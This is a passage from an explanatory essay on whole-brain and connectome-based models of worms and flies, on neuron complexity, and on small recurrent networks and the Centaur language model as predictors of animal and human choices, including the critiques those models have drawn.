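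Brennan and Proekt then tried to detect the start of a backward command from the activity of the 15 neurons. This worked within each worm, but when they averaged the activity of four worms and applied the result to the fifth, detection was no better than chance. Averaging had lost the signal, much as models built from average crab conductances had failed to reproduce single-spike neurons.

Their own model doesn't represent neurons one by one. As a worm switches between forward and backward commands, the combined activity of its neurons keeps returning to similar patterns and traces two loops. The model tracks only which loop the activity is on and how far round it is. It uses the recordings to estimate how likely each position is to follow another about a third of a second later. A model built from four worms correctly identified the fifth worm's command 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted,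 up to 30 seconds ahead, when eleven worms from a separate study would switch from backward to forward. The predicted and actual times had a correlation of 0.74.

The worms were held still, though, so these were not predictions of movement. The earlier researchers had assigned the label "backward" based on the activity of certain neurons, mainly one called AVA. That could have made the predictions circular, so Brennan and Proekt removed AVA from the data, and the predictions still held up.

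The model fits new worms so well because it leaves out what differs between them, but this gives it the same weakness as the finger equation. No part of it represents a connection, so it can't predict the effect of cutting one. It is a phenomenological model rather than a mechanistic one, by the definitions in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025). eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* suggests that people might model the human brain this way too, without knowing what each neuron does. Perhaps they could, but such a model wouldn't explain the mechanism.

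### Signals that bypass the wiring

If the wiring diagram explains behaviour, signals should at least travel along the connections it shows. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* by activating single neurons with light and recording how other neurons in the worm's head responded. For 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured whether the first excited or inhibited the second, how strongly and how fast.

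The results differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because neurons also release molecules that drift to cells they don't touch. A map of synapses can't show this signalling, and some of the responses disappeared in mutant worms that lack much of it. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on anatomy did.

The wiring still matters. The Transmitter describes two preprints from 2025 which found that the worm's synaptic map looks little like its map of activity but can still predict the activity. Two neurons may rise and fall together because a third drives both, so a map of which neurons are active together need not resemble a map of which neurons are connected, even in a network where synapses carry all the signals. The drifting molecules are a harder problem for a simulation, because adjusting the synapses cannot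 add a missing connection where it belongs.

### Starting from behaviour or from molecules

Philosophers and neuroscientists draw opposite lessons from the worm. Eronen and Bringmann, in *On worms, mirror neurons and explaining human behavior*, treat it as the best case a reductionist could hope for, because its nervous system is tiny and completely mapped, and experimenters have studied it for decades. Yet nobody can reliably predict from its neurons what it will do next. Models based on videos of its movements do better, and so does knowing the context. A worm with plenty of food will probably stay put, and one whose food has just gone will probably start searching. Even a single neuron's role depends on context. Activity in the neuron AIA goes with moving forward or with staying in place, depending on whether the worm can smell food.

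They conclude that psychologists should start from behaviour, because the human brain is nearly 300 million times larger. They note that 300 neurons have about 45,000 possible connections, while 30,000 neurons have about 450 million. (They call growth of this kind exponential, but it goes with the square of the number of neurons, which is much slower.)

Eronen and Bringmann say they would change their minds if neuroscientists found variables that let them skip most of the detail about neurons. Physicists can ignore individual gas molecules because, once they know the pressure, volume and temperature, the positions of the molecules make no further difference. Eronen and Bringmann know of no such variables in neuroscience and suspect that neurons are too individual to yield any. Brennan and Proekt's loop and position look like candidates, at least for a worm that is held still. The argument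 from prediction is also weaker than it seems, because knowing that food keeps a worm in place helps predict what worms do but does not explain how the smell of food changes what AIA does.

Boyden and Körding (2025), in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, think the worm looks intractable because nobody has collected the right data. The existing datasets are too small, and the wiring, gene activity and recordings each come from different worms. Boyden and Körding propose to stimulate neurons throughout a living worm while recording from the rest, then map the wiring and molecules of the same worm, and repeat this with many worms. They would build the simulation from the measured effect of each neuron on the others. To test it, researchers would remove an ion channel from the model and from a real worm, and compare the two.

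Measuring everything in one animal is the right way to avoid the problems of averaging across animals, and the proposed test is an intervention rather than another check that the model matches the data. The role of AIA shows how the resulting map could still mislead. If a smell can reverse what a neuron's activity correlates with, a map measured without the smell won't hold when the smell is present, and researchers will need either a map for every state of the worm or a model of how the states change. This makes the commitment to molecular detail easier to justify, since molecules switch the worm from one state to another.

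### A fly brain made of identical units

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but for some purposes its wiring diagram has been easier to use. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Philip Shiu and colleagues simulated the central brain with more than 125,000 leaky integrate-and-fire units. They gave every unit the same threshold and the same time constant, and set the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ by a single rule:

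$$w_{ij} = W\, s_j\, n_{ij}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses anatomists counted, and $s_j$ is +1 if the transmitter that neuron $j$ probably uses is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. The only adjustable parameter is $W$, a single number for the entire brain. Shiu and colleagues chose it so that a standard taste of sugar would make a feeding motor neuron fire strongly.

They then switched on sugar-sensing neurons in the model, noted which others became active, and silenced or activated each of those to see which mattered for feeding. In real flies, they used light to switch the corresponding neurons on or off and watched whether the fly extended its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. They did similar work on the circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae. About nine in ten of the predictions they checked agreed with experiment.

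A score like that has to be compared with what a trivial model would get. If 10 of 100 cell types make a fly extend its proboscis, a model that predicted that none did would be right about 90 of them but useless. Shiu and colleagues' model did better because it identified particular cells that would trigger feeding, and shining light on those cells made flies feed. These successful predictions about interventions used wiring that nobody had fitted to behaviour, so they are much stronger evidence than the 27 simulated worms.

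However, they are evidence about a circuit in which signals travel a fairly short way from taste to feeding, mostly in one direction, so the pattern of connections determines much of the output. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so the model can't show inhibition reducing the activity of neurons that normally fire on their own. Identical units may also do badly in circuits where exact connection strengths matter, such as Noorman and colleagues' small ring for storing a heading.

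### Adding a task to the wiring

Where the properties of the neurons do matter, modellers can try to infer them from the circuit's function. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues did this in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They built a network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types that help the fly see motion. The unknowns were the time constant and resting level of each cell type and the strength of each type of connection. Because the same cell types repeat across the fly's visual system, 734 numbers were enough to specify these unknowns for tens of thousands of neurons.

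Without using recordings from flies, Lappalainen and colleagues adjusted those numbers until the network could detect motion in film clips. They then compared its units with real neurons from 26 published studies and found good agreement. For example, the cell types known to respond to one direction of motion did so in the model. They had trained 50 versions from different starting values, and the versions that were better at the task tended to match the recordings better. Success at a task is usually weak evidence that a model shares the brain's mechanism, but the evidence is stronger here because the wiring had already ruled out most other ways of doing the task.

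In *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026) connected a model of the fly's eye to the whole-brain map and trained only the strengths of existing connections and the neurons' thresholds. The network learned to tell yellow from blue, circles from stars, and which colour had more dots. When both colours covered the same total area, the network was right 64 per cent of the time if one colour had one and a half times as many dots as the other, and 85 per cent of the time if it had five times as many. Flies and people also find larger ratios easier.

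Correig-Fraga and colleagues also trained networks whose connections they had shuffled. When they reconnected neurons at random regardless of distance, the network did better than the fly's, scoring 70 per cent on shapes against 64. The fly's wiring did better only than shuffled wiring with connections as short as the real ones. The study is therefore evidence that the fly's wiring works well for the length of its connections, but not that it is specially suited to counting. Because shuffled networks can also learn to compare dots, the fly network's ability to do so is very little evidence of how a fly does it.

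### What a few recordings add

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar worked out more generally when a connectome determines neural activity, in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025). They simulated a "teacher" network to represent the real brain. They gave a "student" network exactly the same connections, but not the properties of the teacher's neurons, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's output. The student often succeeded, even though its neurons' activity was quite different from the teacher's.

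A tiny hypothetical circuit shows how this can happen. An input $x$ reaches two neurons, which respond with $g_1 x$ and $g_2 x$, and an output neuron adds the two responses:

$$y = (g_1 + g_2)\,x$$

All the connections are known and have strength 1. If the output is always twice the input, then $g_1 + g_2 = 2$, but the two neurons could have gains of 1 and 1, or of 1.8 and 0.2. If a recording from the first neuron shows that its gain is 1.8, we can infer that the second has a gain of 0.2 without recording from it.

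Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found a similar result in large networks with feedback. Training the student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons made its other neurons match as well. The number of recordings needed depends on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons. This doesn't work if the student also has to learn the connections, because it can then match the recorded neurons and still be wrong about the rest. The theory can also suggest which neurons to record first.

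This is the best reason to think that whole-brain models can overcome underdetermination, but it assumes that the student has the right connections and the right kind of equation. In the worm, signals also travel by drifting molecules. A student that had only the synapses would lack some of the teacher's connections, and matching a few neurons might no longer determine the others.

### A virtual fly with a body

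In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms itself and feeds, and presented the fly as the emulation of a whole brain in a body. Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to NeuroMechFly, a Lausanne laboratory's physics simulation of a fly's body.

The lifelike walking is the most striking part of such a video, but it provides the least evidence about the brain. A real fly coordinates its legs largely with circuits in the nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, which Shiu and colleagues' model does not include. NeuroMechFly's developers designed its walking controller, which needs only two numbers, one for each side of the body. With no brain model attached, the simulated fly walks straight ahead if the numbers are equal constants, and if they are unequal it turns, like one of Braitenberg's vehicles.

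The brain model can contribute the step before this, in which simulated sugar or dust on the antennae activates some output neurons and not others. People chose which of those neurons should start which movement. The evidence that the brain model activates the right output neurons comes from Shiu and colleagues' experiments on real flies, and putting the model in a body adds little to that evidence. A better test would be to shuffle the brain model's connections, leave the body unchanged, and see how much of the behaviour remains.

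### How simple is a neuron?

All these models use simple units, and a critic can object that real neurons are not simple. The latest support for this objection comes from a July 2026 study in *PNAS* by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, which Hebrew University announced in *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power of a Single Brain Cell* (2026). To measure how hard a neuron is to imitate, they took detailed computer models of 12 human and 12 rat cells from the cortex and trained an artificial network of fixed size to predict when each cell would spike from the signals arriving at its synapses. The worse the network did, the higher the cell's "functional complexity index". The human cells averaged 0.38 and the rat cells 0.22, and every human cell scored higher than every rat cell.

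The formula, which the researchers give with their data on Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, puts these numbers in proportion:

$$\text{FCI} = \frac{\log_{10}\left[1000\,(1 - A)\right]}{2}$$

$A$ measures the network's accuracy as the chance that it assigns a higher likelihood of a spike to a randomly chosen moment when the cell spiked than to one when it didn't. A network with $A = 0.999$ has an index of 0, and one with $A = 0.9$ has an index of 1. The average indices correspond to an $A$ of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells. The network therefore makes about twice as many errors on human cells, though very few on either.

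Much of the difference comes from the dendrites, the branches that collect a cell's input. The Brighter Side's *Human brain cells may be far more powerful computers than scientists thought* reports that, of 58 measurements of shape, total dendrite area best predicted the index. Human cells have larger dendrites, whose parts can respond semi-independently. The rest comes from the synapses. The researchers assumed, from earlier evidence, that human synapses contain a type of receptor that is stronger and switches on more sharply. In one simulated human cell, activating synapses on a single branch had a modest effect until about 35 were active together, when the response jumped. The result therefore depends partly on the assumption about receptors. The models also left out the active ion channels in human dendrites, because too little is known about them. *Biophysical and computational insights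 from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* adds that, when one representative cell from each species was compared, the human cell was harder to imitate however many layers the network had.

None of this connects the index to intelligence, despite the title of the announcement. A cell could be hard to imitate because it does something clever with its inputs, or because it mixes them in a complicated way that serves no purpose.

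Two months earlier, the physicist Christopher Lynn had published what looks like the opposite result in *Nature Physics*, under the title "Simple input–output dependencies explain neuronal activity". Lynn used recordings from several species and brain regions, and asked how well the activity of other neurons predicts a given neuron if each input counts separately and combinations of inputs have no special effect. The least elaborate model that meets this condition is

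$$P(\text{spike}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)}}$$

This is McCulloch and Pitts's unit with a graded output, and Scientific Frontline's *Behold the neuron, a complicated cell with a simple mission* (2026) notes the resemblance. These units accounted for most of the variability in the neurons' activity.

They could easily have failed. A neuron might fire only when exactly one of two inputs is active. If each input is active half the time, independently of the other, knowing just one of them leaves the chance of a spike at 50 per cent, and the equation above can predict the spikes no better than chance. Evidently few of the recorded neurons behave like this most of the time.

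The two results are compatible, because one concerns what a cell can do with precisely timed signals all over its dendrites, and the other concerns what neurons mostly do in recordings. Detailed models of rat cortical cells show how large this difference can be. When a whisker is lightly touched under anaesthesia, a cell's spikes can be predicted with 97 per cent accuracy from just where on the cell the inputs arrive, how recently they arrived, and whether the cell has just fired. The same cells may need a much longer description when the rat is awake and exploring.

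So simple units are a reasonable choice for a model meant to predict which neurons respond to sugar, but a riskier one for a model that has to get the timing of individual spikes right. Explaining "most of the variability" also leaves some unexplained, and small errors can build up in a circuit with feedback. To find out how much this matters, modellers could take the circuits where Shiu and colleagues' model made wrong predictions, replace the units with more detailed ones, and see whether the predictions become correct. If they don't, the errors probably come from the wiring diagram or from signals that it leaves out.

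## Predicting human and animal choices: networks of one to four units and Centaur

Whereas the worm and fly models started from a wiring diagram, models of choice usually start from a record of what an animal or a person chose and what reward followed. In July 2025 *Nature* published two such models, very different in size, on the same day. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) predicted the choices of individual animals with recurrent networks of one to four units. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), including Ji-An and Mattar, introduced Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on more than 10 million human choices.

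### Learning which option pays

In a reversal learning task, a monkey repeatedly chooses between two options. One pays off 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, until the two swap without warning. The standard account is that the animal keeps a value $V$ for each option and updates it after every outcome:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. This is Rescorla and Wagner's rule for a single cue. The model then converts the two values into a probability of choosing the first option:

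$$P_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how consistently the animal takes the option it values more.

A graph makes departures from the rule easy to see. The rule implies that the change in $V$ after a trial is $\alpha(r - V)$. The graph of this change against $V$ is a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ that crosses zero at $V = r$. If an animal's line is curved, its learning rate depends on how much it already values the option. If the line crosses zero somewhere else, repeated rewards lead to a different final preference than the rule predicts. Nobody can observe $V$ directly, so Ji-An and colleagues plotted a model's current preference instead, measured as the log odds $L = \ln(P_1/P_2)$. For the model above, $L$ is $\beta(V_1 - V_2)$.

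The main rival to this learning rule is Bayesian inference, in which the animal works out the probability that option 1 is currently better. The table compares the two on a preference scale from −1 (for option 2) to 1 (for option 1). After a reward, the simple learner's preference moves a fifth of the way towards 1 or −1, depending on which option gave it. After no reward, it moves a fifth of the way towards 0. The Bayesian learner applies the odds formula to the 70 and 30 per cent chances. For simplicity, the table ignores possible swaps between trials.

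| Preference before | Outcome | Simple learner's change | Bayesian's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Option 2 pays | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | Option 2 pays | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| 0 | Option 1 does not pay | 0 | −0.4 |

A surprising reward changes the simple learner's preference more than an expected one does. It changes a confident Bayesian learner's preference little, because under that learner's beliefs the reward was probably luck. Only the Bayesian learner treats a failure of option 1 as evidence for option 2.

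### One to four units against thirty models

Ji-An and colleagues used eight datasets from six tasks, three performed by animals and three by people. They fitted a separate network to each animal. After every trial, the network received the animal's last choice, the state it led to and whether a reward followed, then estimated the probability of each possible next choice. They divided each dataset into ten parts, trained on eight, used a ninth to choose settings such as regularisation strength, and tested on the tenth. They rotated the parts so that each served as the test once.

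The researchers compared the networks with more than 30 established models. A network with a given number of units predicted held-out choices better than every established model with the same number of changing variables. No network predicted the monkeys' choices better than one with two units. Predicting the choices of mice in the most complicated animal task took four units.

These networks are more complex than their number of units suggests. Each unit has gates that regulate how much of its past state it keeps, so a network of one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 in the established models. Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting. As a further check, Ji-An and colleagues simulated choices with a known model and fitted networks to them, and the best network predicted the choices about as well as the model that generated them. Some of the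 improvements on real animals were modest, and the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they predicted better than the simpler models.

People in such experiments usually complete only 150 to 200 trials. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a small network for each person to copy the large network's predictions. The best small networks for people had 5 to 20 units, but those with two to four units still beat established models of the same size.

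### What the plots showed

The one-unit network fitted to a monkey behaved mostly like the simple learner. Surprising rewards changed its preference a lot, and unrewarded choices moved it towards indifference. But its lines were curved, so its learning rate was not constant, and rewards pushed it further towards one option than the other.

More oddly, when an option gave no reward, its value in the two-unit network drifted towards the other option's value instead of towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues added this drift to the standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did. So one use of the network was to find a missing term in an equation people could already understand.

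Another discovery came from the two-stage task, in which each first choice usually leads to one place and occasionally to another, and only the place determines the chance of reward. Suppose a rat presses the left lever, lands by chance in the place the right lever usually leads to, and finds a reward there. An animal that repeats what worked will press left again, while one that plans will press right, because the right lever is more likely to lead back to that place. Some rats and mice instead became indifferent between the two levers. None of the established models had this feature, and animals that showed it more strongly tended to do better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

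### An algorithm or a summary?

Ji-An and colleagues call such patterns strategies. A strategy could be a procedure that the animal's brain carries out or a compact summary of how the animal's choices depend on its past. The fits are much stronger evidence for such a summary than for a procedure in the brain.

One network could store its preference as a number $x$, while another stores $x^3$ and takes the cube root before each choice. They would always choose alike, but graphs of their internal activity would look different. Plotting the log odds avoids this problem because the log odds depend only on the probabilities of the choices. For the same reason, the plot can't show what stores the preference. In the indifferent rats, repetition and planning might pull in opposite directions and cancel out, or a single process might discount rewards that follow an unusual event. Either could produce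 the same plot.

The summary can still rule out procedures. An animal whose preference changes a great deal after a surprising reward is not doing ideal Bayesian inference in this task, whatever its neurons are like. Ji-An and colleagues also applied the method to an artificial network they had trained to maximise reward in the two-stage task. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks plan, based on how the networks repeat their choices. But this network's plot looked much more like the one for Bayesian inference, and it differed from the plots for animals doing the same task.

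To show that an animal runs a procedure, experimenters would need evidence from its brain. For example, they could look for neurons whose activity follows the drift towards the other option's value, then silence them and see whether the drift disappears. Ji-An and colleagues suggest that their approach may predict neural activity, but the results they report are about choices.

### A habit that looks like a bias

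Two procedures can be hard to tell apart even when both are described in psychological terms. Suppose a psychologist tests whether people learn more from good news than from bad by estimating one learning rate for rewards and another for disappointments. People who tend to repeat their last choice may appear to learn more from good news even if they don't.

Suppose two hypothetical people, Ana and Ben, each value options A and B at 0.5. Ana has a single learning rate of 0.4 and a habit that adds 0.1 to the appeal of whichever option she chose last. Ben has no such habit, but his learning rate is 0.6 for rewards and 0.2 for disappointments. Both have $\beta = 5$, and both choose A.

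| Outcome of choosing A | Ana's preference for A over B | Ben's preference for A over B | Chance of choosing A again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 82% for both |
| No reward | −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1 | 38% for both |

A psychologist who fitted Ben's model to Ana's choices at this point would conclude that she learns three times as fast from good news as from bad.

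A longer sequence can distinguish them. Suppose both choose A and are rewarded, then choose B and are rewarded again. Ana now values both options at 0.7, and her habit gives her a 62 per cent chance of choosing B. Ben values both at 0.8 and is indifferent. But if the psychologist adds a parameter that makes Ben forget a third of what he learned about the option he didn't choose, his value for A falls to 0.7 and he too has a 62 per cent chance of choosing B. Each extra parameter makes a model more realistic, but may also help it match the predictions of rival models.

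An intervention does better than a longer record. If the experimenter hides the outcome of the first choice, neither of them can learn anything from it. Ana will still repeat the choice 62 per cent of the time because of her habit, while Ben will repeat it 50 per cent of the time, with or without forgetting. (This assumes that people don't treat a hidden outcome as a disappointment.)

### Memories that the learning rule leaves out

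The models of Ana and Ben both represent a person's experience with an option as one running value. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues tested this assumption on 617,871 choices made by 862 people. On each trial, a participant pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points, and the average payoff of each key drifted over time.

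Eckstein and colleagues began with the best conventional model they could find, which included forgetting and a habit like Ana's. They then replaced its equations with small networks, relaxing one assumption at a time, and tested every version on people whose choices they had not used in training. Random guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices correctly.

| Model | What can affect learning about the chosen key | Choices predicted |
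|---|---|---|
| Best conventional model | Its last reward and its current value, by a fixed equation | 60.6% |
| Same structure with flexible rules | The same, by any equation | 60.8% |
| With context | Also the current values of the other keys | 65.4% |
| With memory | A separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything in the past | 68.3% |

The second row is the most informative because it shows that no other equation for updating a value from the last reward and the old value would have helped much. The model was limited by what it could remember. The version with memory did as well as the unrestricted network, though it still kept rewards and habits in separate modules. It turns the latest reward directly into a value, without needing the prediction error $r - V$. Its memory of earlier rewards, over both short and long periods, determines how strongly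 the latest reward counts.

One pattern in the choices shows why a running average fails. Suppose a key has just given 60 points. A running average values the key more if it gave 80 the time before than if it gave 40. People preferred the key when it had gone from 40 to 60, as if they expected the rise to continue. The model with memory reproduced this preference when it ran on its own, without being given any human choices. It also came closest to reproducing people's habit of trying all four keys in turn before settling on one. Its internal state helped to predict how quickly people responded, although the model had not been trained to predict this.

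These extra successes make the memory model more credible than its score alone would. Eckstein and colleagues acknowledge that, because they fitted one model to everybody, part of its advantage might come from capturing differences between people rather than how each person learns. The study still gives reason to be cautious about estimated learning rates. If people use a kind of memory that the conventional model leaves out, fitting that model will still produce a learning rate, but the number may not describe any process in the person.

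### Ten million choices in plain English

Each of these models does one task, and someone has to translate that task into numbers. Binz and colleagues wanted a single model that could predict behaviour in any experiment that words can describe. They wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including every choice the 60,092 participants made, and used the text to adjust Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the total, to predict the words that recorded people's choices.

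They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing, and compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialised models from psychology. They also tested it on experiments that differed more and more from those it was trained on. One changed the story in the two-stage task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another had three options where the closest training experiments had two, and a third involved logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. The percentages below, converted from their scores, are the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person made.

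| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments where the two could be compared. The specialised models were at a slight disadvantage, because psychologists normally fit them to each person separately, and here they had to predict the choices of people they had not been fitted to. In the test with three options, the specialised model did little better than guessing, so Centaur's large lead there partly reflects that model's poor performance. But no specialised model could have been applied to so many different experiments.

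Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took to make it, and that its internal activity predicted brain scans better after the training than before. They described the model as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr and colleagues, 2025) reports that Binz and colleagues made a stronger claim in a 2024 draft, where they called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition. Orr and colleagues think Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

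### Predicting a choice and making one

When Centaur predicts a person's next choice, its input includes that person's earlier choices. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out how much this helps. Suppose someone in a reversal task picks option 1 for 55 trials, notices that it is no longer rewarded, and picks option 2 for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first. But if the same model had to generate the choices itself, it would never switch, so it lacks the ability that the task was designed to measure.

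They therefore let Centaur make its own choices in three tasks. In a reversal task, it predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but adapted less well when it had to choose for itself. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. In a task where people explore more if they have more choices left, Centaur's predictions were about as good as a specialised model's, but its own choices did not show this effect. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, it made many more errors than people did.

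Binz and colleagues had run a similar check and reached a conclusion more favourable to Centaur. In the same exploration task, Centaur earned about as much as people did (an average of 54.1 against 52.8) and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In the two-stage task, its simulated players ranged from pure repeaters to pure planners, as people do. For the exploration task, Binz and colleagues reported total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, while the other team measured how the quality of choices changed with the number of choices left. A model can match people on an average without matching how they respond to a change in the task, which is usually what a psychological theory is about.

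### Digits, milliseconds and option A

Other critics looked for situations in which Centaur would behave obviously unlike a person. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. They could also prompt it to give reaction times of one millisecond (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, *Science*).

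The digits are better evidence of how Centaur works than the reaction times are. Human short-term memory has a well-known limit of about seven items, but nothing in Centaur's design imposes one, because it has access to the whole text of the experiment at every step. The reaction times are weaker evidence because Centaur produced them as text, and the time a computer takes to do that is unrelated to how long a person hesitates. They do show that Centaur will produce data that no human could, which matters to anyone who wants to use it in place of participants.

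Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, as Guest and Martin did with network models in general. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues add that nobody has run severe tests of Centaur on the effects that distinguish psychological theories. They argue that even passing such tests would not mean that a model explained anything, but they consider the collection of 160 experiments a valuable resource.

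In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur understands an experiment's instructions. In one condition, they replaced the instructions with "Please choose option A", but Centaur still gave the answers that fitted the original task. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Ding compares Centaur to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers without understanding the material.

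The test shows that Centaur can make good predictions without using the instructions, but its failure to follow the new instruction is harder to interpret. The text still recorded the choices of participants who had received the original instructions. A reader who saw "Please choose option A" followed by a long record of someone choosing both options might reasonably expect that person to carry on as before. Centaur was trained to predict people's choices, not to follow instructions. A fairer test would give the new instruction to real participants, who would presumably choose A every time, and compare their choices with Centaur's predictions before it was given any of those choices. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that Liu and Ding had tried only four tasks, and that Centaur still did best with the original text, but that they had done enough to "shift the burden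 of proof".

### Other language models on the two-stage task

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) asked in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* whether Centaur's training on human choices was necessary. They gave several ordinary language models a file describing the rewards in the two-stage task and sampled each model's answers 150 times per decision. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, gave people's choices a typical probability of 58 per cent, close to Centaur's 60 per cent. They take this as evidence that Centaur's success requires no human-like mechanism.

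Their own control experiment weakens the comparison. When they removed information about the current trial's rewards, which people learn only after choosing, the probability fell to 51 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Centaur did not have that information. The researchers also estimated the probabilities by a different method from Binz and colleagues, and say the scores are not strictly comparable.

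They have a better argument about response times. Centaur's uncertainty comes from the probabilities it learned by predicting choices, and people are generally slower when a choice is less predictable. A model that predicted choices perfectly would therefore predict response times well too, even if nothing inside it resembled human deliberation. Centaur's success with response times follows from its good fit to choices, so it adds little evidence for the model.

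Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur's structure against what they consider necessary for a human-like solution to the task. It scored 0.17 out of 1, partly because it doesn't update its parameters after each reward and partly because its memory isn't limited as human memory is. Human memory limits are well established, but the requirement to learn step by step from prediction errors comes from the conventional theory, so the score depends partly on that theory being right. Eckstein and colleagues found that a model that doesn't use prediction errors predicted people better, although in a different task.

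### Can a model without a theory help to find one?

Live Science asked the team behind Centaur about Liu and Ding's findings and had received no response when it published, but the team's earlier statements answer some of the criticism. Marcel Binz told *Science* that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments on a computer before running them with people, or to develop new theories. Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think* says the team plans to look inside the model for patterns that correspond to particular decision processes.

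Binz and colleagues also gave an example of how Centaur could help with theories. In an experiment on consumer choice, people chose between two products that four experts of varying reliability had rated. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices in words. Its explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. When the researchers turned this explanation into equations, it fit the choices better than the models from the original study but worse than Centaur, with a misfit score of 181.7 against Centaur's 72.5.

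They then looked at the choices Centaur predicted correctly and the new model missed. In all of them, people had chosen a product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So people seemed to weigh the number of positive ratings and the experts' reliability together, instead of using one only to break ties. A model that did this scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read how it works.

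For this use, Centaur only has to show which choices are predictable, as the unrestricted network did for Eckstein and colleagues. Its mechanism doesn't matter, so the objection about clocks doesn't apply. The objection does apply to the plan to study Centaur's internal workings for ideas about people. That plan could still produce hypotheses, but each would need testing on people, and the 256 digits suggest that many would fail. Trying out experiments on the model is riskier, because Centaur would have to respond as people do without being given their earlier choices, which Namazova and colleagues found it does poorly.

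### Is the mind simple, or the task?

The essay on toy models in The Transmitter uses Centaur as its example of a model that is too big for its job. Centaur has about 10 million times as many connections as a roundworm's nervous system and 1,000 times as many as a fruit fly's, yet worms and flies also make decisions and learn from rewards. The essay compares Centaur to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that was as large as the kingdom it showed. It argues that a model may need only a few neurons if an experiment reduces the world to a few signals and behaviour to a choice between two buttons.

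That is a good argument against using a huge model to explain one small task, and the example of the rated products supports it. The comparison of sizes is less fair. Most of Centaur's parameters came with Llama, which needed them to handle language, and Centaur uses them to process the text of 160 different experiments. A two-unit network can't process text and receives the last choice and reward as numbers, so a person has already looked at the screen, understood the instructions and decided what matters.

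The same point helps to explain why tiny networks predict so well. Ji-An and colleagues write that small numbers of units are to be expected in tasks with two options and a single kind of decision. In their mouse experiments, one or two units were enough for most animals in the ordinary two-stage task, but some needed up to four when the links between levers and places could also reverse. The extra units presumably reflect the extra demands of the task, since the mice themselves were no more complicated. Some larger networks predicted worse because there were too few trials to train them, so the best size for an animal also depends partly on how long the experiment lasted.

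The task is only part of the explanation, because solving a task is different from predicting how someone else solves it. A model that kept four running averages could do reasonably well at Eckstein and colleagues' game, but it would miss that people playing it remembered trends and tried the keys in order. Even a toy task can reveal some of a person's complexity, given 600,000 choices and a model able to detect it.

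None of these studies fully separates the mind's contribution from the task's, because the people and the animals did different tasks for different numbers of trials. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the same people a series of harder and harder tasks, with the same large number of trials in each, and finding the smallest network that predicts each person well. If two units were still enough when the task required keeping track of ten things, that would be surprising, and we would learn something about the people.

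## Small networks whose insides are fully known

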